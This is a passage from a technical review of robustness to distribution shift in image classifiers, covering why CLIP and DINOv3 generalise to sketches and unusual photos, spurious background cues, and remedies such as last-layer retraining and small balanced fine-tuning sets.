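| ImageNet-A | 4.5 | 31.4 |
| ObjectNet | 36.6 | 44.1 |

This CLIP model scores about 14 points below ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 7 to 29 points above it on the four sets that differ most from ImageNet. Part of its lead on ImageNet-A exists because that set was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, misclassified. The filtering does not explain the other gains, which were unusual for the time.

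Much of this robustness depends on using CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear head on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from a conventional ImageNet model in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five of them: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive loss.

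They ruled out the number of images as an explanation because earlier results showed that more data of the same kind moves a model along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but not off it.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. This text includes the category name for 94% of the images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with category labels. The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but their effective robustness was about the same and well below that of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

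At test time, they tried more than a hundred combinations of category names and sentences as the text input, including sentences made of random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness this way.

The contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, all pretrained on ImageNet images, showed little or no effective robustness. This fits the small and inconsistent gains that Shi and colleagues found on real images.

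Fang and colleagues then tested the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness, the kind of images it is trained on. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photos with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP training produces robust models. They pretrained a network with SimCLR on the photos alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. The resulting model had no text encoder but performed almost like CLIP.

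| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Its effective robustness was also close to CLIP's. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images almost entirely determine CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly, by allowing training on a much wider range of images than people could label consistently. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern for more models. CLIP models trained on any of six web datasets were robust, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet photos were not.

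The networks in these experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so the conclusion relies on the linear trend holding over a wide range of accuracies. The YFCC test changed the source of both the unlabelled and the labelled images to YFCC, so it does not show that a network pretrained on varied images would stay robust if its labels came only from ImageNet. Radford and colleagues' results with a linear head suggest that it would lose much of its advantage. Fang and colleagues did not determine which property of the web images matters.

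### Similarity between training and test images

One possibility is that web collections contain the test sets, or pictures much like them. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R count as shifted because they look unlike ImageNet's photos, but they may look very much like other images on the web. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on the collection was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35% correctly when the most similar training image was quite different, and up to 69% when it was a duplicate.

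They then removed the similar images and trained again. They started from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the cosine between features from a CLIP encoder, and deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that one. After this, the web collection was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet is.

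Applying the procedure to all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R. It changed by little more than a point on the other four sets. A conventional ImageNet model as accurate as these CLIP models would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

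The procedure deletes a sketch of a dog if it is similar enough to a test sketch of a dog, but keeps most other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left in the pruned collection were drawings, paintings or other renditions. For a stricter test, they labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to 98% precision, which discards many usable images but lets few wrong ones through. This produced one set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets.

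The table compares CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images. The scores are average accuracies, in per cent, on five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The ratio stayed near 0.4 for most rendition sets as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images. This suggests that adding more photographs would not close the gap, although nobody has run this test on billions of images. The strict filter also discarded ambiguous images such as collages, but adding renditions back was enough to recover the loss (middle row).

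The two studies are consistent if CLIP needs some drawings in its training data but not drawings of the objects it is tested on. It could then combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photos of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs. In 2023 the researchers raised this possibility but did not test it. The later experiments give it some support, since a model trained on many photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

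On photographic shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), however, CLIP trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full mixture. Web photographs vary more than ImageNet's in ways that help with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, even without drawings in the training set.

### Spurious features in web data

Web images have their own misleading patterns. Most photos of polar bears show snow, so a network that matches images with captions can use snow as a cue for the words "polar bear". Standard distribution-shift test sets may not reveal such errors, because researchers built many of them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

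Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test set for CLIP, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected recent wildlife photos from iNaturalist of animals that are also ImageNet categories, discarded unclear photos, and labelled the background of the rest. A CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M then classified the photos. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photos with the background where the model was most accurate in an "easy" group and photos with the background where it was least accurate in a "hard" group. The set has 45 animals, 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The same model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

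| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labelled | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
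| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, labelled | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, labelled | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images barely changed the drop. Larger networks did better, and so did networks trained on datasets filtered strictly for quality.

Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these spurious features. The difference is modest when the models are equally accurate on the easy photos. The ViT-B/16 trained on filtered web data and the one trained on ImageNet both score 85.0% on those photos and differ by 4.4 points on the hard ones. For the filtered ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt-L, the gap is 1.6 points. The selection also puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because the set includes only animals on which a CLIP model struggled. There is firmer evidence that CLIP models of every size lost accuracy on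 the hard photos, so none of the web collections had removed the problem.

A simple model shows why CLIP's loss does not stop CLIP from relying on the background. Each image belongs to one of two classes and has one feature for the object, with average strength 1 and variance σ², and one for the background, with average strength μ. In training, the background almost always matches the object. Wang and colleagues proved that if μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, CLIP's loss produces a zero-shot classifier that misclassifies roughly half or more of the images whose background belongs to the other class. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which 80% of each category had a particular background colour. CLIP's loss made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object.

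Later work disputes how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolates the animal from its surroundings before classification. For two CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gap between easy and hard photos stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without this step. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. For example, a vulture in a tree may be smaller in the frame than one in flight, or show a different side. If so, CounterAnimal still measures a real weakness, but only part of it is reliance on background.

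Relying on text creates other errors. *From What to How* (2025) identifies more than 220 failures of CLIP on ImageNet categories, involving ambiguous names such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual cues. CLIP was less affected by spurious cues than ordinary linear classifiers were, but it did significantly worse with ambiguous names and writing in the image.

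*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) tested 22 image-text models on misleading writing, ImageNet-A and generated images designed to confuse a classifier. SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, did best overall. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP, which is another case where resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to natural shifts.

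### Learning from images alone

Captions are scarce in many fields, and in microscopy or satellite archives there may be none. DINO, the self-distillation method behind DINOv3, needs only images. For each crop, the student and teacher networks output a probability for every one of a large number of "prototypes", which are categories without names that take shape during training. If t_k is the teacher's probability for prototype k on a large crop, and s_k is the student's on a different crop, the loss is

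−Σ_k t_k · ln s_k.

Training adjusts only the student, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. If the teacher gives three prototypes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.84. It would fall to 0.64 if the student matched the teacher. It would fall to zero if both networks put all their probability on the first prototype for every image, but the features would then be useless. DINOv3 prevents this collapse by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that each batch is spread evenly over the prototypes. Another loss term pushes the features of different images apart.

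In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) take two large crops and eight small ones from each image and use 256,000 prototypes. They add a second loss on small patches, which trains the student to match the teacher's output for parts of the image hidden from the student. The network has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as its predecessor, DINOv2. In long runs, classification kept improving while the features of individual patches deteriorated. The researchers fixed this by training the network to keep the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of itself. This mostly helped tasks such as outlining objects and had a mild effect on classification.

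### DINOv3 on shifted images

Siméoni and colleagues tested classification by freezing each backbone, training a linear head on ImageNet's labelled training images, and applying the same head to the shifted sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. PE (Perception Encoder) and SigLIP 2 are recent image-text models, and ViT-22B is a network with 22 billion parameters trained on labelled images.

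| Model | Trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PE | images and captions | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
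| ViT-22B | images and labels | 89.5 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |

DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by 5 to 13 points on the four shifted sets, but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet. On a logit line with a slope of 1, that ImageNet gain would correspond to a rise on ObjectNet from 66.4% to about 68.7%, but DINOv3 scored 79.0%. The true slope could be steeper, but most of the ObjectNet gain looks like effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is small, the gain was 1.9 points.

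PE scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher than DINOv3 on all four shifted sets, and DINOv3 had the lowest corruption error of any model in the comparison. No network trained without text or labels had previously come this close to the best image-text models on ImageNet-type classification. The comparison with ViT-22B is weaker evidence because its scores come from an earlier paper with a slightly different test procedure, and Siméoni and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable. ViT-22B is ahead on ImageNet-R and behind on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but the procedure could account for some of either difference.

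The models in the table also differ in size and training data, so we can't conclude from it that self-distillation is a better objective than matching captions or predicting labels. PE trained on 86 billion samples, and ViT-22B on a private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images. DINOv3's first training phase used about 4 billion samples (a million steps of 4,096 images each).

Web-DINO shows how much data and training procedure matter within a single family of methods. It also has about 7 billion parameters and uses the DINOv2 approach, but its developers did not curate the training images. On ImageNet-R, it scored 15.5 points below DINOv3 and 5.5 points below the much smaller DINOv2. Larger size did not guarantee higher scores for image-text models either. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on ImageNet-R and 71.9% on ObjectNet, below DINOv3 on both.

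Data selection explains part of the difference between Web-DINO and DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues trained versions of their model on different data for only 200,000 steps. ObjectNet accuracy was 70.3% with raw images from the pool and 72.8% with their full mixture, a gain of 2.5 points. The finished DINOv3 leads Web-DINO by 9.3 points, and longer training and the other changes to the method probably account for much of the remaining gap.

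The frozen features also performed well in object detection, where a model finds and names every object in a picture. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen backbone. It scored 65.6 on the standard COCO test and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same categories under six kinds of shift. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 65.3 and 64.0 with 2 billion trainable parameters.

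### ImageNet and art in DINOv3's training data

Siméoni and colleagues assembled DINOv3's training images from three sources. The largest is a set of 1.7 billion Instagram images, chosen by grouping a larger pool into clusters of similar images and sampling evenly across the clusters. The second is a set of images from the same pool that resemble those in selected research datasets. The third is a group of public datasets used directly, including ImageNet and its larger version with about 22,000 categories. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet images. In a million steps, the model saw about 410 million images from these batches, equivalent to some 320 passes through ImageNet's training set.

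DINOv3 was therefore pretrained extensively on the same photos later used to train its linear head. This probably raised its ImageNet accuracy, although it is less clear how it would help with sketches or unusual viewpoints. It also weakens the claim that the model needed no human annotation. The loss uses no labels, but people had sorted and checked ImageNet's pictures, and the choice of research datasets influenced which Instagram images went into the mixture. The linear head was trained on all of ImageNet's labels, so the reported scores are not low-shot results either.

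If DINOv3 behaves like CLIP, its scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (91.1%) depend partly on having trained on paintings and cartoons. Its training data is likely to include plenty of art, because people post a great deal of it on Instagram and the collection samples evenly across clusters of similar pictures. Training DINOv3 on photographs alone would show whether its scores depend on art, as the same experiment did for CLIP. Its gains on ObjectNet are harder to explain this way, because ObjectNet contains only photographs, and CLIP kept its robustness to photographic shifts when trained without drawings.

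## Which kinds of shift pretraining helps with

CLIP and DINOv3 are far more accurate on sketches, renditions and odd viewpoints than ordinary ImageNet models, but pretraining barely helps on some other test sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line relating ID to OOD accuracy for 78 public networks trained on ImageNet from random weights, then compared 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with that line. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness (OOD accuracy above the line), but on ImageNet-V2 the best of them had only 1.80 points. The 55 networks covered many architectures and pretraining methods, and the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the small gain on ImageNet-V2.

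Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike anything in its task data, but does not undo biases the model learns from that data.

### What the training data decide and what the starting point decides

Their argument starts from logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier. An input x gets the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and the classifier predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss

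L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

where the sum runs over the training inputs x and their labels y. A pretrained model and a model trained from scratch differ only in the weights they start from, w_init.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The training inputs must all lie in a subspace W, so there is at least one direction in which they never vary. The loss must also have a minimum. This rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, since the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew. Under these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

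ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the training data.

The proof is short. Each step of gradient descent with step size η adds

η · Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x))

to the weights. Every term is a multiple of a training input, so the whole step lies inside W and never touches the perpendicular part of the weights. Inside W the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches that point from any start.

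For example, suppose a classifier separates cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements, body shape and eyeshine (the reflection of a flash in the animal's eyes). Every training photo was taken by day, so eyeshine is always 0. Three of the four photos with a body shape of +1 show cats, and three of the four with a body shape of −1 show dogs. The best weight for body shape is then ln 3, or 1.10, because it gives a predicted probability of 75%, which matches the data. The table follows two classifiers through the same training, with weights listed as (body shape, eyeshine).

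| | Pretrained start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | (0.3, 2.0) | (0.2, −0.5) |
| Weights after training | (1.10, 2.0) | (1.10, −0.5) |
| Probability of "cat", daytime photo (1, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of "cat", night photo (−0.5, 1) | 81% | 26% |

The two classifiers agree on every daytime photo but disagree about the night photo. If it shows a cat, the pretrained classifier is right. Pretraining could equally have left a harmful weight of −2 on eyeshine, and training on daytime photos would not have corrected it. Real networks can also inherit unwanted sensitivities from pretraining. In a 2022 study by Hadi Salman and others, cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture. Tennis balls are an ImageNet category but not a CIFAR-10 one, and a network trained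 only on CIFAR-10 mostly ignored them.

The theorem covers linear classifiers trained to convergence, and it separates the two parts of the weights more sharply than happens in practice. If a few training photos had some eyeshine, the loss would have a single lowest point, and long enough training would erase the effect of the starting weights. Training of deep networks also stops well before that. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a very low learning rate or for very few passes, it stayed close to its robust starting point and kept some effective robustness even against a bias in the training data. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted images, so a developer would have little reason to choose them.

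### Tests on in-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every input from the new setting could reasonably have come from the training source. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, but these proportions are reversed in use. This shift is in-support because the training set already has some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a model that relies on the surroundings will do badly. Any other shift, such as the one from day to night, is out-of-support.

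To test the rule, they altered ImageNet to make two shifts of each kind. They tinted images by mixing each pixel with a fixed colour in the ratio 75 to 25.

| Shift | Training images | Shifted test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour specific to their category, half a random colour | all have a random colour | in-support |
| Label shift | 500 categories supply 80% of the images, the other 500 supply 20% | proportions reversed | in-support |
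| Unseen tint | no tint | all have a random colour | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

They fine-tuned CLIP and AugReg, another pretrained network, and compared both with the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip, and close to none on the spurious tint and the label shift. Training a linear head before fine-tuning the whole network, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not change this. The reference line is less well supported than the one for ImageNet-V2, because it comes from checkpoints of a single network rather than from dozens of separate networks.

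Effective robustness mostly stayed near zero when the researchers made the biases stronger or weaker. But pretrained networks did better than the line predicted when the spurious tint was strongest, with 90% of the images in a category sharing that category's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that with so few counterexamples, the shift is close to out-of-support, and that pretraining helps a network learn more from the few it has.

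Natural shifts usually mix both kinds, so the researchers divided three shifted test sets. They trained a classifier, itself a fine-tuned CLIP model, to tell ImageNet photos from those of the shifted set. From its output for an image x they estimated how much more likely x is under the ImageNet source than under the shifted one:

ratio = [ P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x) ] · [ n_shifted / n_ImageNet ],

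where each n is the number of images from that source in the classifier's training mixture. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support part. For ImageNet-Sketch, the mixture had about 51,000 sketches and 100,000 ImageNet photos, so a sketch counted as in-support if the classifier gave it at least a 28% chance of being an ImageNet photo.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
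|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. Out-of-support images are harder and so leave more room for improvement, so the researchers weighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The gap narrowed but remained large. The in-support results for sketches come from only 162 images, so each image changes accuracy by 0.6 points.

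ImageNet-V2 fit this pattern less well. The classifier placed four-fifths of the dataset's photos in the out-of-support part, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because its photos are slightly harder, as Recht and colleagues had suggested, rather than unfamiliar. This explanation is plausible and also answers the original puzzle. It implies that a classifier can detect a difference between two sources that has little to do with why models fail.

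### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

If pretraining leaves biases in place, a developer needs another way to remove them. One is Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. It has two stages:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the head, and train a new linear head on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common.

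The method only works if the backbone still represents the feature that matters. The researchers checked this on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 4,555 birds are on the matching background and 240 are on the other. They also trained a network on a version with no mismatched birds. It reached only 38.4% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, but 94% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its head gave the background too much weight.

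These networks started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may have supplied the bird features. The researchers therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images that join a digit to a second picture. Retraining the head usually recovered the harder feature, even when the easier one matched the label perfectly. Recovery was poor when the digit matched the label perfectly and the second picture was a CIFAR-10 vehicle. Shi and colleagues found that supervised features had lost information about the vehicle in this same combination.

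The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other colours in celebrity photos, and blond men make up only 1% of the images. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. CivilComments is the toxic-comment task.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
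| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

All the networks in the first two rows were pretrained on ImageNet or on text, so the figures for ordinary training show how much bias can remain after pretraining. Deep Feature Reweighting did about as well as Group DRO but needed group labels only for the small held-out set. It lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

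The method helps much less with new image styles. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photos and photos with altered textures, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose only from 23.8% to 27.2%. A new head cannot use a feature that the backbone never learned. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks also sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. They found that training the head on selected features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses last-layer features, but rescales them and removes the correlations between them before training the head. It covers DINO features as well as supervised ones.

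### Combining the two remedies

FMoW suits a combination of pretraining and Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer, because models must handle both later years and under-represented regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst region and used 100 networks trained from scratch on different amounts of data as the reference. Fine-tuning a CLIP network and retraining the last layer of a network trained from scratch each gave some effective robustness, and doing both gave the most.

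They also compared the images each remedy corrected, meaning those that the baseline often got wrong and the improved model usually got right over 64 runs. The two sets overlapped little, and the combined model corrected most of both. This is better evidence than the accuracy gain alone that the remedies fix different failures. But the retraining step used FMoW's shifted validation set, so some of the benefit may have come from labelled examples of the shift rather than from balancing the regions.

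In a second test, every shifted image posed both problems. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that 80% had a colour specific to their category, then tested on randomly tinted images with a black border. Pretraining and training on randomly tinted images overlapped more in which images they corrected than the two remedies had on FMoW. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

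### Fine-tuning on 64 examples

If pretraining can supply the variety missing from a task's own data, the labelled set may only need to be unbiased, not large or diverse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full training set had very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch, presumably because it still used gender as a cue.

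They then built a training set of 64 images from 32 photos of women. For each photo, they made a copy in which only the hair colour differed:

1. They gave the photo to InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, with the prompt "change the hair color to blond". For women who were already blond, the prompt asked for brown or black, chosen at random, because asking for "non-blond" hair gave inconsistent results.
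2. The editor often changed skin tone or eye colour too. The researchers therefore used an existing outline of the hair in each photo and kept only the changes inside it.
3. They blurred the edge of the outline so that the edited hair blended into the original picture.

Each woman appears once with blond hair and once without it, so her age, hairstyle and background cannot help predict the label. Unlike balancing by group, this pairing does not require the developer to list the misleading cues in advance.

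Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, and the model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs also had high effective robustness, but needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy. The pretrained model also generalized better from women to men, who were absent from the fine-tuning data. A set of 64 unedited photos of women, half of them blond, also produced a robust model, though the edited pairs worked better.

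The result is an average over 64 randomly drawn sets, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of photos. But the researchers chose the learning rate by measuring accuracy on other labelled images, so the whole procedure used more than 64 labels. Hair colour is also easy to edit without changing anything else, whereas adding or removing a tumour in a tissue slide without changing the staining or surrounding cells would be much harder.

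Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) note in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* that recent pretrained image models still rely on backgrounds. They fine-tuned such models on 1,500 ImageNet photos, three from each of 500 categories. One AI model proposed typical parts for each category, such as a long beak, and another found them in the photos. Fine-tuning then made predictions depend more on those regions and less on the rest of the image. Accuracy improved on five shifted test sets for three models, including DINOv2, and also for categories outside the 500. Here too, a small set of images was enough because the models already had good features.

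### Three broader comparisons

Other studies, which compare kinds of shift without using effective robustness, seem at first to contradict the rule. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. They built three shifts from labelled attributes such as shape and colour: spurious correlation, low-data drift (some values of an attribute are rare in training) and unseen data shift (some values are missing from training).

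Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet was among the best methods for unseen data, the only kind of shift it should help with by the rule of thumb. It was also consistently the best method for low-data drift, and it improved results under spurious correlation, where the best method was a generator that learned to change the misleading attribute in the training images.

Much of the conflict comes from what they measured. They reported the change in accuracy relative to an ordinary network, but pretraining usually raises accuracy on familiar data as well, so higher OOD accuracy need not mean any effective robustness. The low-data and spurious-correlation tests also included a few examples that broke the pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of language models by Lifu Tu and others, which found that pretrained models generalise better from such counterexamples.

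Wiles and colleagues also found that pretraining did not always help on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the two realistic datasets, even though new hospitals and new cameras are clear cases of unfamiliar data. A network may learn little from ImageNet photos about how tissue staining varies. Pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts, but only if the pretraining data contain something relevant.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five shifted datasets and found large differences between them. Three of the networks were pretrained without labels on ImageNet, using either MoCo, a contrastive method, or MAE, a form of masked prediction. The other four were pretrained with labels, on either standard ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images. Each network is either a ResNet-50 or a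 ViT (a transformer for images). The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, OOD accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for iWildCam.

| Pretraining | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, Group DRO | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 |
| MoCo, ViT | 84.7 | 86.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 |
| MAE, ViT | 81.7 | 87.4 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 |
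| Labels, ResNet-50 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 |
| Labels, ViT | 76.3 | 87.0 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 |
| Labels (21k), ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 |
| Labels (21k), ViT | 88.5 | 92.6 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 |

The Waterbirds results do not clearly contradict the rule, although the shift there is a spurious correlation and changing only the pretraining data raised a ViT's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 88.5%. The experiment included no network trained from scratch, and worst-group accuracy also rises when a model simply becomes better at recognising birds. Even the ordinary training drew equal numbers from each group, which already removed much of the bias. With Group DRO, the gap between the two ViTs shrank from 12.2 to 5.6 points, and the six weaker networks were all within two points of one another. The choice of pretraining therefore mattered most when less was done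 to correct the bias.

Self-supervised pretraining was not generally better than supervised pretraining. Among the networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet, it did better on Waterbirds and FMoW. On iWildCam, the ViT pretrained with labels beat the two self-supervised ViTs by 4.9 and 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a distinct object requires features learned from labels, while MAE's patch-by-patch training suits tissue and satellite images, which have no single main object.

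Real shifts often occur together. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues had defined, for instance a misleading background colour together with unseen object colours. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 62.4% to 81.5% on the five datasets with controlled shifts, and from 53.9% to 61.6% on Camelyon17, FMoW and iWildCam. It improved the average for every method they trained. Many of the controlled training sets had only one or two hundred images, so some of the gain is the ordinary benefit of pretraining when data are scarce.

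Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and adding other shifts to it made almost no further difference. A comparison with zero-shot models, which never train on the biased data, somewhat supports the rule. Most methods with ImageNet pretraining beat the zero-shot models on low-data drift, unseen data and the two combined, but most did worse than the zero-shot models whenever a spurious correlation was present.

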